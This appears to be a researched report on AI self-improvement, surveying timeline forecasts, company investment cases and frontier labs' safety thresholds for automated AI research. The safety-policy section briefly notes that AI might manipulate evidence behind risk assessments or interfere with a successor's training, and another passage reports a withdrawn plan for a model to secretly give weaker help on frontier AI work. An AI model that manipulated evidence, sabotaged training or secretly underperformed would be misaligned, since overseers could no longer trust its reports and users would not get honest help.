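People who forecast AGI are often predicting different events. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports a 2023 survey in which almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They estimated that AI could download and fine-tune an open language model by itself as early as 2028. Agents were already doing this in early 2026. Someone who counts such fine-tuning as self-improvement, and self-improvement as AGI, could cite the survey for 2028, while someone who defines AGI as AI that can do every job could cite it for 2047.

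*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that a "timeline" might refer to, from the development of a system with particular abilities to the death of everyone on Earth. Four events matter most for self-improvement: AI assists with AI research, AI does all of it, AI matches professionals in most work, and progress accelerates sharply. The first has already happened, so people disagree about the other three.

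### The chain of milestones in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known forecast based on self-improvement. It describes a scenario in which AI at a fictional company, OpenBrain, takes over coding and then the rest of AI research. In the scenario, AI progresses from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027.

The group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, now uses these milestones:

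- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Each milestone is supposed to bring the next one closer, because automated coding speeds up experiments and automated researchers design better AI. The first two milestones compare AI alone with people alone, as Cotra's parity does.

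Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that the year in the title of *AI 2027* was their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the event will probably happen after 2029. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for a milestone slightly stronger than Automated Coder, while the project's own model gave December 2028. He explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

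In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. At that pace, the scenario's one-year period between automated coding and superintelligence would take about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the 65% estimate to 75%.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmarks and data center construction. AI's speedup of research, on which the whole second half of the story depends, was at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. This is a fair reply to the charge that AI was not useful, but revenue doesn't measure the research speedup, because customers pay for many things besides AI research.

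### How the authors revised their dates

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts moved later after publication and then earlier again. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April, their medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Part of the change came from new data suggesting that time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced this to one year. At a steady doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

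In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that avoids time horizons. It starts from $u_0$, the factor by which AI currently speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that the gain above 1 doubles every $d$ months:

$$u - 1 = (u_0 - 1) \times 2^{t/d}$$

Here $u$ is the speedup after $t$ months. Kokotajlo's estimates were a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20 for Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. The answer depends heavily on the starting point:

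| Speedup in August 2026 | Basis | Months until the speedup is 20 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's second trial | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 13 | Fall 2027 |

Kokotajlo was struck that this method, the time-horizon method and a revenue-based method all gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs to all three by judgment. The authors admit that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

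METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues more than anything else had. In November, they wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

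They estimate that the 1.7-fold speedup from AI implied by METR's figures is five months ahead of the scenario. Even without further acceleration, extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line also leads to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. But another of their methods, which extrapolates how productive staff say they are with AI, gives mid-2028.

The 1.7 figure is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's pace had risen by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of the increase in each case, it would account for a speedup of about 1.2 to 2.1 times.

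### Other forecasts of automated research

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in May 2026 that AI systems would be able to design their own successors by the end of 2028, according to AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year*. This milestone may be easier to reach than a Superhuman AI Researcher, though the two sound similar. A system could design a successor that is only slightly better, or do it at great expense, while its company still preferred to employ people.

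A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". In the article, Clark and Marina Favaro call this "not inevitable". A Chinese news report, 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, says they thought it could happen within two years or sooner. "Could" commits them to very little, since an event with a 10% chance could also happen. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a target rather than a forecast.

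Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but neither forecast gives a date for automated research.

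Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecasts a broader event. In February 2026 he was 90% confident of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, according to cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*. Anthropic had separately predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make that prediction precise enough to test and argues that it is unlikely to come true.

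### A panel and a survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asks about something much broader than AI research. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The panel's definition of AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their valuable non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

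The panelists forecast when most of them would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. People often quote these years without the assumption. If we treat the experts' median answers as a single forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only $0.8 \times 0.5$, or 40%.

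An AI company could automate all its research with an unreleased model and still not have AGI by this definition. It might also lack AGI if its model did every office job very well but cost ten times as much as the staff.

Anthropic's survey measured expectations about a narrower ability, making a Nobel-level discovery. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to do this by 2030. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, dates the survey to August 2026 and gives the sample as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. If everyone thought the chance was 55%, all of them might say they expected it.

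The same survey also shows that a question's meaning can depend on who answers it. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, but more than half of Anthropic staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work, compared with only 5% of US workers. Many Anthropic employees write software or study AI, so their answers, unlike those of a nurse or an electrician, are partly forecasts about the automation of AI research.

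Sorted by event, the main forecasts are:

| Event | Who made the forecast, and when | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all the coding | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Median of mid-2028 |
| | Halstead, August 2026 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| AI can do all AI research | Clark, May 2026 | By the end of 2028 |
| | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably in 2027 |
| | Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
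| AI can do virtually all office work | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| | Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it comes this century |

Definitions explain some of these differences but not the largest one. Top-Expert-Dominating AI must at least match top experts, so it is more capable than the panel's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues expect it about twenty years sooner. The panel's conditions on cost and availability might account for a few years. The panel also answered six months before METR's assessment and didn't have to assume that nobody slows development.

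Most of the remaining disagreement is probably about acceleration. None of these forecasts directly gives a date for a sharp acceleration, but anyone who expects automated research and superhuman office work within the same year is predicting one. A panelist could accept that AI will do all AI research by 2030 and still expect AI to need decades to learn law, management and everything else.

### Who has been accurate

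Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take 6 to 18 months.

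The worst forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were closer, but they gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

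Todd, who is more bullish than most, includes his own mistakes. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

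AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a much worse record for prominent people. Only one of the five predictions it had settled by August 2026 came true. But the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and counts those that come true late as misses. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 failed on those terms, though Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by May 2026. This fits Todd's rule, but the prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 does not.

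### Why a good record on benchmarks is weak evidence

Todd's review is a good reason to doubt very late dates for particular abilities. It is much weaker evidence that AI research will soon accelerate itself, because someone could have made most of the successful forecasts without any view about a feedback loop. Todd attributes many of his errors to uncertainty about whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, and a forecaster who just extended that trend would have done well.

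An explosion and a fizzle can also look alike at first, as the growth models show. Suppose a forecaster considers them equally likely and thinks this year's benchmark scores had an 80% chance of occurring on the way to an explosion and a 70% chance on the way to a fizzle. Those scores should raise the forecaster's probability of an explosion only from 50% to 53%. Ten more benchmarks wouldn't add much evidence if the same general trend drove them all.

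Benchmarks also favor work that computers can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while those on random internal tasks at AI companies are only a third to a half as long as on METR's. Time horizons are therefore 40 to 60 times as long on the easily checked tasks as on the companies' internal ones, so a forecaster could be right about performance on easily checked tasks and still badly misjudge performance on the companies' own work.

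So far, *AI 2027* can be graded only on the period in which people still direct the research, but its most important claim is about what happens afterward. The closest test is how well its authors have predicted AI's speedup of research, and their record is poor. The original scenario predicted far too large a speedup for early 2026. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November, but they later inferred a speedup that large from METR's report.

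## Self-improvement as a research goal and an investment case

AI companies have to decide how to use their chips and staff before anyone knows which forecasts are right. Chips that serve customers earn money immediately, while chips that run experiments, or run the agents that design those experiments, earn nothing until someone finds a better method. A company that plans around self-improvement gives up some immediate revenue because it expects each improvement to make the next one cheaper.

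Suppose a company spends $100 million to find a training method that makes its later research 10% cheaper. If the next discovery is just as hard, it will cost $90 million. If it is 15% harder, it will cost about $104 million, and the company was wrong to expect it to be cheaper than the first. The first method was still a good investment if it saved $300 million on training in the meantime.

### OpenAI's intern and researcher

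In a livestream in October 2025, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that the company aimed to build an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman expected the intern to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and he said OpenAI might completely fail to meet these goals.

Altman offered the second target partly in place of a date for AGI. Asked when AGI would arrive, he said the term had become "hugely overloaded", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. He said OpenAI would build an automated researcher and define what that meant "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". This is close to Toner's advice to name a milestone, but OpenAI still had to explain what would count as reaching it.

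OpenAI's explanations of its automated researcher have varied. The Decoder reported Pachocki's original roadmap, and TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quoted a description of the researcher as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, March 2026) gave a fuller account and reported that the project had become OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years.

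| | Research intern, due September 2026 | Automated researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, in The Decoder | Significantly speeds up human research | Runs independent research projects |
| March 2026, in Heaven | Handles tasks that would take a person a few days | Many agents working together, like "a whole research lab in a data center" |
| September 2026, from OpenAI | Carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment |

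On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target "according to our measurements". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had chosen and defined the goal and measured its own progress, and that nobody outside the company could check the result.

Heaven had already reported in March that the standard was a few days' work, so OpenAI didn't invent its definition in September to fit the results. The bigger problem is that the definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the intern can get. An agent that finished one in five of these multi-day tasks, with a person correcting it every few hours, would arguably qualify. People often had to intervene even in shorter tasks. Gear Live fairly points out that human interns need managing too, but OpenAI could still reach the target with a system that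 saved its researchers little time.

The October version is harder to satisfy because it requires a significant speedup of human research. OpenAI says only this about such a speedup: its data fit a widespread impression among its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". Gear Live suggests watching whether OpenAI releases better models faster than before. That would be more informative than counting tokens, although extra compute could also speed up releases.

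The second target has changed in a more important way. The 2025 descriptions emphasize autonomy, while the September 2026 announcement describes a researcher that works under human supervision. The two are compatible, since a scientist can run a project independently and still report to a supervisor. But if people still directed the work, OpenAI could meet its 2028 target without meeting Toner's condition that no humans be needed.

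OpenAI also distinguishes the automated researcher from RSI. It wants automated research to make advanced AI cheaper and to help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. But it says these reasons "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI admits it doesn't yet know how to get there safely.

### Anthropic's compute multipliers

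Anthropic made its case to investors in the fall of 2026, before selling shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies must file before such a sale, is dated October 26, and its presentations began on November 10.

Anthropic's statement about "compute multipliers" comes from the video for those presentations, in a section on compute with the co-founder Tom Brown. There was no official transcript, so Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, extracted one with transcription software. A compute multiplier is a method that gets more out of the same computing power. Brown's section defines total effective compute as the physical capacity multiplied by all the multipliers discovered so far:

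$$E = P \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n$$

In the video's example, a model takes 100 units of compute to train. With a multiplier of 4, Anthropic could train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train one that would previously have needed 400. If it then found another multiplier of 1.5, the 100 units would be equivalent to 600. These multipliers are gains in algorithmic efficiency, which has historically improved about threefold a year. At that rate, a multiplier of 4 equals about 15 months of progress.

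The video emphasizes that multipliers "stack", but this alone doesn't make progress accelerate. Suppose every multiplier is 2. One company finds one a year, while another finds one in the first year, two in the second, and so on:

| Year | Effective compute, one new multiplier a year | Effective compute, one more each year than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 8 times |
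| 3 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 4 | 16 times | 1,024 times |

Both companies' multipliers stack, but the growth rate rises only at the second. Anthropic predicts the second pattern. As Anthropic approaches RSI, according to the video, "Claude will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself", and their number will grow "faster and faster". The prediction is both that AI will do the research alone and that progress will accelerate, but the first could be true without the second.

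Multipliers don't always multiply together in full, either. One method might save compute by removing bad training data, and another by helping the model learn less from bad data. A company that used both would get a combined multiplier smaller than the product of the two, because both methods fix the same problem.

The video's main example of Claude's work is impressive, but the task was different from finding a new training method. Moving Claude to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. Even two dozen engineers working for two months would equal four years of one person's work. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. That job had a known goal, and engineers could compare the output with Claude's output on other chips. Finding a new training method is less predictable because nobody knows in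 advance whether one exists.

Anthropic also tells investors that its multipliers are hard to copy, which matters because a multiplier gives a company an advantage only until competitors find something equally good. But Anthropic sells access to Claude, so competitors could use Claude to look for their own multipliers. Its terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. In June 2026 it went further and announced that Claude Fable 5 would secretly give less effective help with frontier AI development, but it backed away from this policy after researchers protested, as Willison recounts. Anthropic can still use each new model internally before selling it, which gives it a temporary lead.

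Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Avoiding that loss is a defensive reason to invest. It can be a good reason for each company even if the industry as a whole gains little, because competition could force companies to pass most of the savings on to customers.

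### Sekhon's investment thesis

At the Agentic AI Summit in Berkeley, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called RSI a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending, according to The Information. The article's headline goes further and describes the spending as "actually a bet on" RSI. But Sekhon's phrase implies that the thesis has other parts, and Google can also use its chips to answer searches or rent them to cloud customers.

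It isn't obvious why better AI researchers would justify buying more chips, since better methods reduce the compute needed for any given model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason. He uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labor, by people or AI, and $K$ is compute for research. If AI doubles $L$ and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 46% faster. An additional chip also becomes 46% more useful, because there are now twice as many ideas to test. The company therefore has a reason to buy more chips until $K$ has doubled too, at which point progress is twice as fast.

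Tadepalli argues that once we account for this extra compute, AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration falls below half, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. His argument relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to buy, which is weaker evidence than a record of its purchases. But it shows how Sekhon's thesis could make sense without an intelligence explosion, because AI that only made research labor more productive would make chips more valuable.

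Full recursive self-improvement (RSI) would strengthen the effect. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic thinks progress would then depend almost entirely on the amount of available compute. Companies that already owned the most chips would have a large advantage, which is a reason to buy chips early.

### Recursive Superintelligence and other start-ups

Large AI companies can pursue self-improvement alongside their existing business, but AI researcher Richard Socher's start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, was founded to pursue it. When the company announced itself in May 2026, it was four months old, with fewer than 30 employees and no released product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). It had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion.

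GV, a venture capital fund owned by Google's parent company, led the investment with another fund, Greycroft. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* summarizes the reasoning as "AI is code, and now AI can code", and concludes that AI can improve itself. This is too simple, because most of a model's abilities are in its weights rather than its code, and testing new training code takes compute.

Socher defines self-improvement strictly. He told Brandom (2026), in *What happens when AI starts building itself?*, that asking AI to make something better, even a machine learning system, is "just improvement". His company's approach is open-endedness, which means building processes that keep producing new and interesting results, as evolution does when species adapt to each other. One example is rainbow teaming, in which one AI searches for many ways to make another produce harmful output. Developers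 then train the second AI to resist these attacks, and the cycle can repeat for millions of rounds.

Rainbow teaming is useful, and Socher says all the major laboratories now use it. But AI research often lacks the clear opponent and fairly clear measure of success that rainbow teaming has. According to The Decoder, Recursive plans to automate AI research first and then other sciences, where the results may be even harder to check.

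In July, Recursive signed a $410 million, multi-year agreement with Amazon's cloud business. That equals 63% of the $650 million in funding Recursive announced in May, which suggests that compute will be its main expense. In Amazon's announcement, Socher said Recursive's research system could already "outperform years of human optimization" and that its advantage "will compound" as its research loops run autonomously. SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD invested in Recursive. Both make AI chips, so they could profit from this kind of research even if Recursive fails.

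Other groups have adopted the goal. Sakana AI, a Japanese research company, opened an RSI Lab in 2026, according to an article from DeepLearning.AI. The article quotes Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who thinks that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way of continuing self-improvement. If he is right, the compute bottleneck is a bigger problem for a start-up than for Google.

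### Removing people or working with them

In March 2026, Elon Musk said that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" on improving xAI's Grok models, according to ABC News. His statement describes a trend, and it could be true of a company where people still made every important decision.

Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, propose a different goal in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They argue that companies should build AI specifically to do research with people. They call this "co-improvement" because both the people and the AI are supposed to become more knowledgeable and capable.

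Weston and Foerster think co-improvement would be faster than autonomous self-improvement, because people and AI are currently good at different things. Major advances in AI have often combined new data with a new method. In image recognition, for example, an advance came from training a neural network called AlexNet on ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs. Researchers find such combinations only after many dead ends, and a good AI collaborator could help them search. Weston and Foerster also think co-improvement would be safer, because people could see how the research was developing and steer it, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal.

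Weston and Foerster propose treating collaboration as a skill to train directly, rather than making general models smarter and hoping they also become good at collaborating. AI became good at coding partly because developers built tests and training data for it, and the two researchers want the same for choosing problems, planning experiments and analyzing errors with people. They also want AI to improve the quality of research, not just increase the number of papers.

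The argument that collaboration between people and AI is faster has weakened since its publication in December 2025. The Athanor agents did well without research advice from people, and having to get human approval had only held them back. But people chose Athanor's problem and tests, so collaboration could remain the faster way to decide what to work on, even after AI can run most experiments alone.

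Weston and Foerster expect AI to eventually surpass people at every task, and successful co-improvement to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. Once AI alone does better research than people and AI together, which is Cotra's supremacy milestone, keeping people involved will slow the work down. Safety might still be a good reason to involve them, but a company could no longer claim that doing so was also the fastest way to make progress. Companies with strong competitors would then be under pressure to follow Musk's approach.

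### What companies actually fund

Companies' total spending on compute is poor evidence of how much they are betting on self-improvement. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports OpenAI's research targets alongside a $1.4 trillion compute plan, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. But companies can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, train the next model or run research agents. A company that expected no self-improvement might still want most of those chips if it expected its sales to grow.

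How a company divides its compute would be much better evidence. OpenAI's researchers already use agents heavily, and the company could have sold that computing time to customers, so it is at least giving up revenue to have AI help with research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute, along with how much of their research AI leads and how well people oversee their agents. If the share of compute going to AI-led research kept rising while customers were willing to pay for the same chips, that would be strong evidence that a company believed its own plan.

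Recursive's budget is easier to interpret because the company launched without a product to sell, so nearly all its early spending has to go to research or the people and equipment that research needs. Weston and Foerster's proposal, by contrast, is a position paper by two Meta employees, and it doesn't show that Meta has put any money into co-improvement.

### Whether the case needs an intelligence explosion

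For a large company, automating research can pay off without any acceleration. Let $B$ be what the company spends on training and research each year, $s$ the share that a new method saves, and $T$ the number of years before competitors catch up. If we ignore any benefit after that, the investment pays off when its cost is less than

$$s \times B \times T$$

A company that spends $20 billion a year would save $1.5 billion from a method that cuts its spending by 10% for nine months. It could spend $1 billion finding the method and still make a profit, even if the next method were much harder to find. A start-up that spends $200 million a year would save only $15 million from the same method.

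This is why the case for Recursive depends more on sustained rapid progress. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its S-1, according to Mowshowitz, or about 200 times what Recursive had raised. Suppose both companies pay the same price for compute and neither raises more money. If Anthropic's methods became three times as efficient each year and Recursive's four times, Recursive's advantage would compound, as Socher predicts, but it would take about 18 years to offset the difference in funding. If Recursive's became ten times as efficient each year, it would take a little over four. Even that would require only steady growth at a much faster rate than Anthropic's, not accelerating growth. Recursive could also sell its methods to a larger company, or sell itself, so its investors might do well without either an intelligence explosion or a lead over Anthropic.

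The spending on data centers is harder to justify by cheaper research alone, because most of the money eventually has to come from customers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, its $800 billion of compute commitments equal almost 12 years of revenue, though they don't all fall due at once. But revenue had risen 45% in three months, and if it rose that fast for another year, the commitments would equal less than three years of revenue at the new rate. Steadily better models and more customers could be enough to justify the spending, and Anthropic already had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

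An explosion could still matter to investors who think it unlikely. Suppose a data center project costs $100 billion and will return $90 billion from ordinary business, with a 5% chance of another $1 trillion from an explosion. The expected return is $140 billion, so the project is attractive only because of that 5% chance. If the chance were 0.5%, the expected return would be $95 billion, less than the project's cost. Sekhon's "key part" could refer to a bet like this, or just to AI that makes research cheaper and chips more useful.

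## Self-improvement as a trigger for safeguards and slower development

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind invest in automated AI research but also consider it dangerous. Each has a safety policy with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Most of the thresholds concern direct harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. All three companies also have thresholds for AI research, although it does no direct harm.

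One reason for using self-improvement as a trigger is that faster progress leaves less time for testing. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months and needs three months to test it. If the pace of progress doubles, an equally large step arrives every three months, and testing takes up the whole interval. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that automated AI research alone could make all the other threats it covers develop very quickly. Risk reports can also fall behind. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and at double the pace, six months brings a year's worth of progress at the old rate.

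The other reason is that people understand less of the work. If a model designs, runs and summarizes a thousand experiments, its supervisors may see little more than the summary. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates that AI might do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. A model used throughout the company could also interfere with the training of its successor.

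### The thresholds of three companies

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost. It is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, probably because of automation. For this second condition, Anthropic has to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate there would be without significant help from AI. It also has to be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, and continuing the trend has to seem likely to bring further acceleration.

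Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain. At twice the rate, a year would bring two such gains, or 81-fold. Anthropic would not count a case in which AI sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much, leaving overall progress constant. The threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which the company admits has been difficult to define in practice. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, was still current in early December, according to Anthropic (2026).

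OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* distinguishes accelerating AI research from automating it.

| Threshold | What the company measures | Level | Who decides | What must follow |
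|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated research | Ability to replace staff, or the pace of progress | All research staff, or double the pace | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Stronger security, monitoring and alignment tests; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI: High | Help to researchers | Like giving each one a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | OpenAI's leaders, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Strong security, and no deployment until risks are low enough |
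| OpenAI: Critical | Research ability, or the pace of progress | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The same | Safeguards during development, which halts until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | The pace of progress | Substantially faster than in the past because of AI | Google's internal governance bodies | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
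| Google DeepMind: automation | Ability to replace staff | Any Google team working on improving AI, at competitive cost | The same | The same, with a higher level of security |

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way.

All three companies make the final decision themselves. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on an online forum, argues that independent bodies should decide instead, because the companies have a commercial interest in continuing. It points out that self-improvement was the only category of risk for which OpenAI listed no outside evaluators when it released GPT-5.5. It also objects that OpenAI's framework never defines the safeguards for Critical, the level at which the company promises to halt development, or what would make a research scientist "superhuman" when models already beat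 people at some narrow tasks.

### One model under three policies

In a hypothetical case, a model doubles a company's rate of progress. People still choose the research projects, and staff and compute grow as before.

The model would probably cross Anthropic's threshold through the second condition if the acceleration seemed likely to continue, but it might not if the gain were a single jump. OpenAI would very likely rate it High, since doubling the whole company's pace takes more than giving each researcher a good assistant. OpenAI would probably not rate it Critical, because if the old pace was that of 2024, a new generation that used to take 20 weeks would now take 10, and the framework requires four weeks. Google DeepMind would probably count it under acceleration, because an earlier version of its framework gave a doubling as an example. It wouldn't count under automation, because people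 still direct the work.

The baseline could change these verdicts. OpenAI compares progress with 2024. If the company was already moving two and a half times as fast as it did then, the same model would double that to five times the 2024 pace and could become Critical after several months.

Anthropic's policy distinguishes between doubling researchers' productivity and doubling the rate of progress. By Kwa's formula, a model that doubled productivity would make progress only about 46% faster, which falls well short of Anthropic's second condition.

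### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

In an early amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. On November 10 it filed another amendment saying it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and on the company's overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier. In the card, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner concludes that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

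An expectation is a sensible trigger if progress might accelerate quickly. OpenAI's test of pace requires several months of very fast progress, and three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 15 months' worth of 2024 progress before the test was met. But outsiders can't easily check a company's expectations about unfinished models. In this case they had some independent evidence, because METR had estimated five days earlier that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate was so uncertain, and so close to the threshold, that Anthropic could reasonably have said it had observed a doubling or that it had not.

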